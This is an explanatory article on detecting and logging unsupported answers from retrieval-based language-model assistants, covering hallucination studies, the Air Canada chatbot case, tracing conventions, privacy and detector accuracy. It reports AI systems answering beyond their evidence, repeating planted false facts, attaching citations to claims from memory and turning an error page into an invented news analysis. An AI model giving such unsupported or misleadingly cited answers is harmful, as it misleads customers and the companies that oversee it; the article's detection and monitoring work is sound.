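# Detecting and handling unsupported answers in deployed language-model assistants

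## Unsupported answers and how a deployed assistant produces them

A language-model assistant answers questions in ordinary prose using a large language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Companies put these assistants on their websites and internal networks to answer questions about products, policies and procedures. Such assistants usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The passages supply information the model could not have learned in training, such as the contents of private documents or last week's price change.

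Such an assistant can still give an unsupported answer, which is one containing at least one factual claim that the evidence available to the assistant does not back, whether or not the claim is true. The better-known term is hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models" and attributes their persistence partly to tests whose scoring rewards guessing. The two terms overlap, but a correct guess can be unsupported without being a hallucination in OpenAI's sense. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, also distinguishes contradicting the source, such as by giving a wrong dose, from adding a claim the source does not contain. Omissions and refusals count as neither because they invent nothing.

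### One question, step by step

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances online has a support assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day from the company's manuals, delivery terms and returns policy. A customer who has been asking about a coffee machine types, "can i still send it back if i opened it?"

In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) divide what happens next into five stages. A rewriter turns the message into a better search query, here something like "return period for opened coffee machine". An embedder converts that query into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. The company has already cut its documents into short chunks and stored a vector for each, so a retriever can fetch the chunks nearest to the query, perhaps twenty. A reranker sorts those by relevance and passes on the best few. Finally,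 the generator, which is the language model itself, receives its instructions, the question and these chunks (the retrieved context) and writes the reply. Some systems leave out the rewriter or the reranker.

If the customer then asks whether it is too late for *this* machine, the assistant needs a delivery date as well as the policy. An agent, meaning an assistant whose model chooses its own next step, can call a tool, such as a lookup in the order database, and add the result to the evidence. It can also search more than once. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes the agent's choice at each turn between answering now, searching again, and declining.

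Retrieval helps little with that choice. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a web cache reports a miss when it lacks a page, but a semantic search always returns its quota of passages, even when the index doesn't contain the answer. If the clause on opened goods is missing, the coffee-machine query still retrieves chunks about coffee machines and chunks about returns. These look relevant, and the model has to detect that the one necessary fact is missing.

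Assistants told to abstain when their documents lack the answer often answer anyway. Chen and colleagues told twelve open models, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions whose passages were insufficient, and some also refused many questions they could have answered, up to 29.7%. These models are small by current commercial standards. The result also depends on the kind of insufficient passage. Chen and colleagues mostly used near misses, passages about the right people and events without the needed fact, which search engines tend to return. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports a test in which a model told to answer only from its context received three true but off-topic passages and abstained in all 147 runs. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is loose.

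### Four kinds of answer

An answer can be true or false and supported or unsupported, in any combination, so the coffee-machine question has four possible outcomes. Suppose the company's current policy allows 14 days for opened goods.

| Kind of answer | What the retrieved context contains | Reply | Result of a check against that context |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | Current policy: 14 days | "14 days" | Pass |
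| True but unsupported | Nothing on opened goods | "14 days", recalled from the European Union's rule for online purchases | Flag |
| False and unsupported | Nothing on opened goods | "30 days", a common period in retail | Flag |
| False but faithful | Last year's policy: 28 days | "28 days" | Pass |

Both the lucky "14 days" and the wrong "30 days" arose because the search missed the clause and the model answered from its training instead. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) measured how often three commercial RAG products do this, using canary questions, whose answers the researchers had confirmed were missing from the document collection. The products answered 16.7%, 22.2% and 98.1% of them. Of the 74 answers given, 45 were correct. On the full set of 1,000 public-knowledge questions, all three products were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered, so ordinary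 accuracy scores barely reflect the difference. The canary set was small, with 18 questions asked three times each, and the researchers work for the vendor with the lowest rate, though its lead over the second product could be due to chance.

An unsupported answer is a problem even when it is correct, mainly because the model can't be relied on to answer correctly when only the company has the information. Naveed and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks a company chatbot what GDPR stands for. The search fails to return the relevant section, but the model answers correctly from its training, so nobody notices that the search is broken until someone asks about an internal procedure.

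This kind of answer may be very common. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, examined 1,609 of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. He found that 39% were correct and fully backed by the cited sources, 52% were correct but had at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were incorrect. These categories don't exactly match those in the table, because Webb judged correctness only on the question asked but judged support on every claim in the summary. His employer, Oumi, builds detection models, and it could not see exactly which text Google's model had received. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble what people search for. The 52% figure probably shows that correct answers often contain unsupported claims, but not how often to expect this elsewhere.

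An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false, because the source is wrong. skohlmeier (2026) notes in *Generally Available*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, that an index that was fresh last month may hold stale content today. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, typically a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. Six open models of up to 14 billion parameters kept the original value in only 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that could be decided, and repeated the planted error in the rest. One model kept the true date 16.3% of the time when the false one was more than a century off, but only 4.6% of the time when it was off by two to five years, and a stale policy is usually only slightly wrong. The largest model did better than these figures suggest, since in about a quarter of its records it reported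 the planted value but also gave the original and objected to the source. It could do so only because it had seen the fact in training, and no model has a memory of one shop's returns policy.

Readers can't rely on citations to tell which claims came from the model's memory. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of the claims made from memory had a citation.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

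A wrong answer first harms the person who believes it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to its reply, travellers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. But under the policy on a page linked from the reply, they could not apply after travel. The customer bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

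Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information its chatbot provided. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of system the chatbot was. The chatbot may have invented its false reply or accurately copied outdated text, so the case can't be placed in the table.

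### Why ordinary monitoring misses it

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its handbook for reliability engineers, recommends that software teams monitor four signals: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how full the system is). An assistant can invent a returns period without changing any of them. The server still responds in two seconds with HTTP 200, the web's code for success, and *FailureAtlas* (2026) observes that standard monitoring tools record this as a success regardless of the text. Google's chapter counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an error, but adds that only end-to-end tests can detect it.

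An end-to-end test needs a known right answer to compare against. The appliance company can and should write fifty test questions with reference answers and run them every night. Naveed and colleagues note that experts have to write those reference answers and revise them whenever the documents change, and that real users' questions have no reference answers.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant agent that produced badly wrong text while its monitoring showed no fault and all 4,286 of its automated tests passed. A logging bug had saved an HTTP 400 (bad request) error page where the agent expected news. The model treated the error text as source material and wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), which the agent delivered as a routine digest. Wu studied 22 incidents over eight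 weeks, all chosen because they had a silent phase, and estimates that a person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures. These figures come from one system, documented by the person who built it. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, looked more widely and classed 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, though one category in that count is silent by definition, and the count can't include incidents that nobody noticed.

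### Where a check can run

A check can run at three points in the life of an answer, and each leaves something different still preventable.

Before generation, the assistant has passages but no answer. A check at this stage tests whether the context is sufficient. If it isn't, the assistant can search again, ask the customer something or decline before it writes a bad answer. Chen and colleagues built a small scorer for this that takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on a single graphics processor, or about six minutes of computing for a full day of the appliance company's questions. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, it ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But it can't detect when the model later misreads a good passage.

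After the assistant generates a reply but before the user sees it, a check can compare the reply with the source passages and block it if they don't support it. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, sells such a check. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that it scores each reply for grounding in the source and relevance to the question, and blocks replies that score below a threshold the AWS customer sets. The user has to wait while the check runs. Many assistants stream their replies word by word to seem quick, but AWS warns that with streaming, an irrelevant reply can reach the user in full before the check marks it as irrelevant.

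Checking an answer after delivery is too late to protect that customer, but it lets the company correct the reply and prevent the next one. Nobody is waiting, so the checks can be slower and more thorough. Microsoft offers continuous evaluation of a sample of live traffic, with alerts when quality drops below a threshold. However, sampling misses the unsupported answers that fall outside the sample. If 500 of the day's 10,000 answers were unsupported and the company examined 200 at random, it would expect to see about 10 of the 500.

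None of these checks catches the reply taken from last year's policy if it uses only the retrieved context. Catching that error requires outside evidence, such as the current policy or a complaint, and complaints arrive after the reply has been delivered.

### Measuring a detector

Any automatic check that scores an answer for likely lack of support or likely error is a detector, and detectors make mistakes in both directions. Keep the illustrative figure of 500 unsupported answers a day, and suppose a detector produces these counts:

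| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Supported | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| All answers | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of bad answers that the detector flags, is 400 out of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate, the share of good answers it flags, is 950 out of 9,500, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged answers that are bad, is only 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%. If the company withheld every flagged answer, it would block 400 bad answers but also deny 950 customers a good answer.

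Precision is low because bad answers are rare. With *u* for the share of answers that are unsupported, *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate:

precision = *uR* / (*uR* + (1 − *u*)*F*)

If the company improves its documents until only 1% of answers are unsupported, the same detector's precision falls to about 7%. Abbas and colleagues had this problem when they tried to flag claims drawn from memory, and precision was at most 45% across their six models.

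Many detectors, and some assistants, also attach a confidence to each answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. If an assistant gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, it is calibrated at that level if 800 are right and overconfident by 15 percentage points if 650 are. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful detector. An assistant that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to hold back. Also, not every score between 0 and 1 is a probability. A threshold of 0.7 in Amazon's check doesn't mean that 70% of the replies scoring 0.7 are grounded. The same reply can score differently in the two versions of the check that AWS sells, so AWS tells customers who switch to retest their thresholds on their own data.

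## What to log so that an answer can be checked later

A company needs a record of past answers, and of the passages the model had when writing each one, to retest a detector's threshold or look into a complaint. Asking the assistant the same question again is a poor substitute because the documents or the model may have changed since, and even an unchanged model can answer differently the second time. Air Canada could have used such a record to show where its chatbot's 90-day rule came from.

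This record is usually a trace of every step the assistant took to answer one question. Each search, tool call or model call has its own entry, called a span, with its start time, duration and any data the developers attach. A shared identifier links the spans.

Someone who sees only the final answer will often blame the wrong step. Naveed and colleagues examined 1,500 runs of five open-source RAG systems stage by stage. Of the 357 runs that ended in a wrong answer, 71% had a fault somewhere before the generator. It is also easy to blame the search when the generator is at fault. In their example, a company chatbot tells an employee that the documents don't give the number of days of parental leave. This looks like a failed search, but the logs show that the model received the chunk with the number and didn't use it.

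### One record, field by field

Suppose the customer with the opened coffee machine got the wrong reply, "30 days", although the policy allows 14. A full trace of that answer might look like this:

| Field | Content in this case | What the company can't work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Trace 7f3a, conversation c-5518, third question | Which searches and model calls belong to this answer |
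| Question and earlier turns | "can i still send it back if i opened it?", after two messages about a coffee machine | What "it" referred to |
| Rewritten query | "return period for opened coffee machine" | Whether the rewriter lost a detail, such as "opened" |
| Decision to search | Yes, topic "returns" | Whether the assistant skipped a search it needed |
| Full ranked results | 20 chunks with version and score; returns-07, on opened goods, is ninth | Whether the search found the clause |
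| Chunks passed on | The reranker's best four, without returns-07 | Whether the reranker dropped the clause |
| Exact text sent to the model | Instructions, conversation and four chunks | Whether the model ever saw the clause |
| Versions | Prompt 12, model snapshot, index of December 3 | Whether the errors began with a particular change |
| Tool calls and results | Order lookup, success, delivered November 24 | Whether a wrong date came from the database or the model |
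| Answer | "You can return it within 30 days." | What the company told the customer |
| Detector scores | Grounding 0.31, threshold 0.7, detector version 4 | Whether the detector missed the error |
| Fallback | None, because the check was on trial and could not block | Whether the customer saw the answer |
| User action | Opened the returns form, then asked for a person | Whether the answer was any use |

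With this record, an employee can find the cause in a few minutes. The clause was in the collection and the search found it, but the reranker left it out of the four chunks it passed on. If the log held only those four chunks, the employee couldn't tell whether nobody had written the clause, the search had missed it, or the reranker had dropped it, and each problem needs a different fix. The exact text sent to the model also rules out the possibility that the model received the clause but failed to use it.

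Storing that text for every answer takes space, so developers may prefer to store only the chunk IDs and rebuild the text when they need it. This works only if the company keeps old versions of every chunk and prompt, and if nothing changed the text on its way to the model. Some systems cut an overlong context without reporting it, and the rebuilt text would then contain passages the model never received. To detect such changes, developers can also store a hash of the text as sent, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any character does. If the rebuilt text has the same hash, it is what the model received.

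The log should store each tool result with its status code. If the agent that mistook an error page for news had stored the code 400 with the text, a simple rule could have caught the mistake.

Automatic checks depend on these fields too. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from a maker of tracing software, warns that its evaluators receive only the data on the span they target. If the search results are on one span and the answer is on another, a judge model (a language model prompted to grade another model's answer) will grade the answer without the evidence. The guide also includes a short program that flags any number in an answer that doesn't appear in the retrieved context. If the developers didn't log the context, the program compares each answer with an empty text and flags every number.

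### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Most of these fields already have agreed names in the semantic conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation. If every tool records the responding model under `gen_ai.response.model`, a company can change its monitoring vendor without rewriting its code.

The conventions for generative AI are in use but unfinished. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that version 1.42.0 moved them in June 2026 from the main collection to their own repository, where the working group can revise them on its own schedule. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) found them still labelled "Development" there, with no official release as of August 21. Greptime (2026), a database company, dates the fields for evaluation results to version 1.38 and the span for searches to version 1.40, so software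 built on versions before 1.40 has no standard place to record search results.

The default settings are a bigger problem for checking answers. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that standard tools record model names, durations and token counts (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), but leave out prompts and tool arguments unless a developer turns them on. If the appliance company installs such a tool with its default settings, it won't be able to check any of the day's 10,000 answers, even though it will have a trace for each one.

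The names and defaults in the table below come from the version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* that predates the move, and from the field list in its *Gen AI*.

| What to record | Field name | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested, model that responded | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes |
| Why the model stopped writing | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Yes |
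| Instructions to the model | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| Conversation and context sent | `gen_ai.input.messages` | No |
| Answer | `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
| Search query, ranked results | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | No |
| Tool arguments, tool results | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| Detector's score, its explanation | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value`, `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation` | Only if the detector writes them |
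| Fallback, user action | None in the list | The company has to add its own |

The first row has two fields because a model's name may not identify the exact version that answered. A request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated snapshot such as "gpt-4-0613". If the provider later points the name at a newer snapshot, the company's answers can change even though the company changed nothing, and only the second field will record the new snapshot. The prompt has a field for its name but none for its version, so the company should put the version in the name or add a field.

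For search results, the conventions specify at least an ID and a score for each document. To check an answer later, the record also needs the document's version or a hash of its text, because the text can change while the ID stays the same. The returns policy, for example, may have kept its ID when the returns period went from 28 days last year to 14 this year.

Software advertised as supporting the conventions may follow them only in part. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) compared and ranked thirteen tools. Some replaced the standard names with their own, one sent every number as text, and another attached tool calls to the parent step instead of giving each its own span. When names don't match, dashboards show zeros and no error message, so a reader may take a zero under "flagged answers" to mean that no answers were flagged. Groves works for Datadog, which competes with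 some of the lowest-ranked tools, but the ranking doesn't affect the advice to send a test question through the system and read the raw record it produces.

Some companies log only at a gateway, a single point through which all their calls to model providers pass. Wang, whose employer sells one, points out that a gateway can't record searches, tool calls or planning that happen inside the application. Even when every stage is an outside service, the calls can be hard to tell apart. The rewriter and the generator often use the same model at the same address, so Naveed and colleagues sometimes had to infer a call's stage from its position and content. Developers can avoid this by labelling each call with its stage when they make it.

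### Linking a search to what came of it

A trace covers one answer, but the customer may act on that answer several turns later or on another day. In *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2027) propose Layered Agentic Retrieval Assessment (LARA) to connect the answer with the later action. They work at Adobe, whose design tool Express has both an ordinary search page for templates and an assistant that searches for the user. On the search page, someone who types "birthday invitation" might see 40 templates and click on one, and the click is evidence about the quality of the search. The assistant picks a template itself, so the user never sees the other 39. The user may then export the finished design in what the logs count as a new session, with no record connecting the export to the search.

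LARA adds four fields:

| Field | Where it goes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `retrieval_id` | Every search | A unique identifier |
| `returned_asset_ids` | Every search | The full ranked list, before the model filters or reorders it |
| `consumed_asset_id` | Every action by the user or the agent | The item used |
| `source_retrieval_id` | The same action | The `retrieval_id` of the search that supplied the item |

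Suppose the appliance company's assistant searches twice in one conversation, and both searches return the form for a postage label, ranked sixth in the first search and first in the second. The next day, the customer downloads the form from the second reply. The download record includes the form's ID and the second search's ID, so the company knows which search led to the download and how high it ranked the form. The company couldn't identify the search from timing alone, and a log organised by session would miss the next-day download and show that the customer left without doing anything.

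The third field suits a design tool better than a support assistant. It is clear which template an assistant placed in a design, but when an assistant writes a paragraph from four chunks, nobody can be sure which ones it relied on. Citations don't prove which chunks it used, because models also attach them to claims from memory. For text answers, the company can record which chunks the model received and which it cited, and should keep the two lists separate.

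Liang and colleagues recommend starting with the full ranked list of search results. The company has to save it when the search runs, because the original order is lost once the model filters the results. Even without the other three fields, the company can use the list and a set of relevance labels, from people or a judge model, to score every search regardless of what the user did afterwards. In LARA, this is the only way to detect a failed search when the model answers from memory instead, because the user then behaves as they would after a successful search.

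Adobe Express used none of the four fields when Liang and colleagues wrote, so LARA is still a proposal and has no results yet. They could calculate from the existing logs for August 2026 that 1.51% of searches returned nothing and that users clicked about 1.05 times per set of results, but not how many of the results were relevant.

Those figures also cover very little of the assistant's activity, because retrieval ran on only 0.31% of prompts. Most of the others probably needed no search, since about 82% of the activity was generative editing, such as changing a colour or a font. But the planner, the component that routes each prompt, can also make mistakes. If it sends "find me a birthday invitation template" to the editing function, there is no search record to score. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend logging how the planner interpreted each prompt and what it decided to do, even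 when it decided not to search. Express saved the planner's query only when a search followed, and saved the user's words for only about 65% of prompts.

Nobody knows how many searches the planner missed. Liang and colleagues provisionally put the share of chat prompts that call for retrieval at 10.7%, and suggest that the gap between that figure and the 0.31% of all prompts that triggered a search might be a first estimate. That gap probably exaggerates the problem, because the 10.7% covers only the chat window, while the 0.31% covers the whole assistant. Other figures in the paper imply that chat accounts for only about 4% of the assistant's use, and 10.7% of 4% is roughly 0.4% of all prompts, which is close to 0.31%.

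A support assistant should search far more often than a design tool, so the answers it gives without searching are easier to review. If the appliance company's assistant answers 300 questions a day without searching, an employee can read 100 of those answers. If 20 of them needed a search, the assistant is failing to search when it should about 60 times a day. The log should state "no search" explicitly, since an empty field could also mean that the logging failed.

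### How much to keep

A trace with the full prompt and the text of 20 chunks might take up 50 kilobytes. For the appliance company, that comes to 500 megabytes a day, or about 180 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop. Services with millions of users can't store every trace so easily, so they keep a sample. OpenTelemetry also warns that the content of a single call may exceed the size limits of monitoring systems.

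The simplest way to choose which traces to keep is to decide at the start of each request. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that may be needed at that point: the type of operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. These are all set before the model answers, so this method can't preferentially keep traces with bad answers. Tail sampling makes the decision after the trace is complete, so it can use the detector's score.

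The detector in the earlier example flagged 1,350 of the day's 10,000 answers and caught 400 of the 500 unsupported ones. If the company keeps a random 5% of all traces, it will have about 25 of the unsupported answers. If it also keeps every flagged trace, it will store about 1,780 traces and have about 405 of them. Each stored trace then needs a note of why the company kept it, because unsupported answers make up 23% of this collection but only 5% of the traffic. An analyst who didn't know how the company had chosen the traces would badly overestimate the error rate.

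Tail sampling still discards the traces of about 95 of the 100 unsupported answers that the detector missed, and without a trace the company can do little with a complaint about one of them. A company with modest traffic can avoid this by keeping every trace until most complaints have arrived, and only then sampling. A week is too short for questions about returns, because a customer may discover the error only when the shop refuses the parcel.

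### Personal data

OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default, largely because the content is sensitive. Customers type addresses, phone numbers and health details into a chat window. A tool call can add personal data the customer didn't type, such as the name and delivery address that an order lookup returns.

OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content: record none, record it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. It recommends the third for live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, because the company can then control access to the content separately. The company can let only the few people who investigate answers open the conversations, and engineers who watch response times can still use the spans. It can also delete the conversations after some weeks and keep the timings and scores. The version before the move had no common format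 for the reference.

The same document describes a hook, a piece of the company's own code that can change the content before the tracing software records it. The hook is a good place to remove personal data. OpenTelemetry recommends running it on every call, even when the sampling rule drops the span, so a company can keep only a sample of its timing data and still save all its content.

Redaction can destroy the evidence needed to check an answer, though. If a program replaces "delivered November 24" with "delivered [DATE]", nobody can check later whether the assistant was right to tell the customer that the machine could still be returned. The company can run its detectors on the original text and store their scores with the redacted version, but then it can't properly test a new detector on old answers. Consistent stand-ins preserve more of the evidence. If the same person is "Customer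 A" in the question, the order record and the answer, a reviewer can still tell whether the assistant mixed up two customers. Moving all dates in a conversation by the same number of days keeps the intervals between them, so a reviewer can still check whether the return period had ended.

Wang advises companies to write down their rules before they turn on content capture: which systems may capture content, what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may read it. The OpenTelemetry software does not provide these rules.

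### Legal duties to delete and to keep

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. A retention period based on how long complaints take to arrive is easier to defend than an indefinite one.

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its provider (Article 19) and deployer (Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes providers as the developers of AI systems and deployers as their users. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and exam grading. An assistant that ranks a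 shop's job applicants would therefore count as high-risk, but one that answers customers' questions about returns normally wouldn't.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 (Leaseurope, a trade association), but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed them (Cooley, a law firm). The rules for high-risk systems now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027 and to those embedded in products from August 2, 2028 (VdA, a law firm). Article 12 also leaves the contents of the log largely open. It lists purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, but sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A company could probably comply without saving the retrieved passages, and would then be unable to check its answers.

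A court can override a company's deletion schedule. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. In October 2025, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to save new logs as of September 26, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

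A court can also order a company to hand over logs it keeps by choice. In November 2025, the same magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

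## Checking an answer against the retrieved text

Once the log holds both the answer and the passages the model received, a program can compare the two. Most such programs test for entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. For example, "Refunds go to the original payment method" entails "if you paid by card, we will refund your card". "Submit the returns form before your return period ends" doesn't entail that the period lasts any particular number of days.

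### One answer, three claims

Suppose the assistant gave the customer with the opened coffee machine a longer version of its wrong reply: "Your machine arrived on November 24. You have 30 days to return it, even though you've opened it. We'll refund the card you paid with." As before, the model never received the clause on opened goods.

A checking program first splits the answer, usually with a language model, into claims that make sense on their own, for example by replacing "it" with "an opened coffee machine". The program then matches each claim with the evidence most likely to support it. An entailment model gives each pair three probabilities: that the evidence entails the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither. The numbers below are illustrative.

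| Claim | Closest evidence | Entails | Contradicts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine arrived on November 24 | Order lookup: delivered November 24 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Customers have 30 days to return an opened coffee machine | "Submit the returns form before your return period ends" | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| The refund goes to the card used | "Refunds go to the original payment method"; order paid by card | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

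The retrieved text neither supports nor contradicts the second claim. If the model had received the clause that allows 14 days, the contradiction score would have been high. The difference matters to whoever handles the flag, because a contradicted claim is wrong whenever the document is right, while an unsupported claim may still be true. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks answers about company filings and distinguishes the two kinds of claim. The system labels claims without any matching evidence "unverifiable", never "supported".

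How the program splits an answer into claims affects the result. If it divides the second claim into "customers can return opened coffee machines" and "the return period is 30 days", the answer has four claims and half are unsupported, compared with a third before. Two companies could report different support rates for identical answers just because their programs split sentences differently. For this reason, *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test these detectors, treats splitting as part of the detector.

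The program can also match a claim to the wrong passage, which makes a well-supported claim look unsupported. It is safer to score each claim against every passage and keep its highest entailment score, but this takes many more model calls.

### From claim scores to a verdict

The program now has to turn three scores into one decision. The simplest summary is the share of supported claims, which Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, uses for judge models:

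share supported = number of supported claims / number of claims

Another is the mean of the entailment probabilities, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

mean support = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

For the coffee-machine answer, the share is 2/3, or 0.67, and the mean is 0.66. Both are just below the company's threshold of 0.7, so the program flags the answer. But suppose the assistant had added two correct sentences, one on where to print the postage label and one on how long refunds take, and they had scored 0.97 and 0.95.

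| Summary score | Three claims | Five claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share supported | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Mean support | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Minimum support | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The longer answer passes on both averages, although it still gives the customer the wrong deadline. The minimum, which is the score of the worst claim, stays at 0.04. Using the minimum also fits the definition of an unsupported answer, since one unsupported claim is enough to make an answer unsupported.

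A single mistake by the checker can lower the minimum as much as a mistake by the assistant. If a checker independently rejects each good claim 5% of the time, it will reject 14% of good three-claim answers and 40% of good ten-claim answers. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) compared the two methods on summaries, using the same entailment model for both. Given one bad and one good summary, the mean gave the bad one the worse score 68.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the minimum. Since the minimum isn't always better with a noisy checker, the appliance company could use it only for claims that would cost a customer money if they were wrong, such as deadlines and prices, and use the mean for the rest.

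### Three kinds of checker

Small entailment models need the least computing power. The one Faujdar and Kadvani used has 184 million parameters and scored 3.9 answers a second on a laptop without a graphics processor. At that rate, checking the appliance company's 10,000 daily answers would take about 43 minutes. Comparing every sentence with every part of the source took about twenty times as many calls in their test, which would raise the time to about 14 hours.

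A judge model receives the question, the passages, the whole answer and instructions, and it can explain its verdict. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran several judge models on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of real model outputs in which people marked the unsupported parts. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol took 2.0 seconds per answer and cost about $41 per 10,000 answers. They also tested decision models, which return only a verdict and its probability. One of these, pplx, took 0.34 seconds per answer and would cost about 34 cents per 10,000.

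The third kind labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported, which shows where the problem is. *Token-Level Truth*, from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describes one called HaluGate. HaluGate joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into a span, such as "30 days". The check typically adds 76 milliseconds, and 162 in the slowest 1% of cases, so it can run before the customer sees the reply.

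| | Small entailment model | Judge model | Token-level detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One passage and one claim | Instructions, question, all passages, whole answer | All passages, question, whole answer |
| Output | Probability of entailment | Verdict, with quotes and reasons if requested | Unsupported spans |
| Measured time | 0.26 seconds per short check | 2.0 seconds (gpt-6-sol), 0.34 seconds (pplx) | 0.08 to 0.16 seconds |
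| Cost of 10,000 answers | 43 minutes to 14 hours on a laptop | $41 (gpt-6-sol), $0.34 (pplx) | Ordinary processor time |

The times come from different machines and texts of different lengths, so only the large differences are meaningful. HaluGate's token labelling also takes longer as the context grows, from about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens to 365 with 16,000.

HaluGate trades accuracy for speed. On its own, the token labeller has an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 59%. It misses nearly half of the unsupported text, and about a third of its flags are wrong. vLLM therefore added a second stage, in which an entailment model compares each flagged span with the context and drops the flag if the context supports the span. This removes false alarms and separates contradictions from unsupported additions, but it can't recover anything the first stage missed. The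 appliance company could reasonably use HaluGate as a first filter, but it would be a poor final check.

### What judge models get wrong

Two judges can be equally accurate but make opposite mistakes. On the RAGTruth answers, Liu and colleagues found that the judges pplx and gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7% (the average of the share of bad answers flagged and the share of good answers passed). The table applies each judge's error rates to a day with 10,000 answers, 500 of them unsupported.

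| Judge | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Missed per day | Wrongly flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | about 158 | about 300 |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | about 30 | about 2,740 |

The pplx and gpt-6-sol checks are equally accurate, but they suit different uses. If the check can block replies, pplx is the better choice, because gpt-6-sol would block good answers to more than a quarter of customers. If the company only uses the check to choose which answers to examine with a slower method, gpt-6-sol is better because it misses far fewer bad ones.

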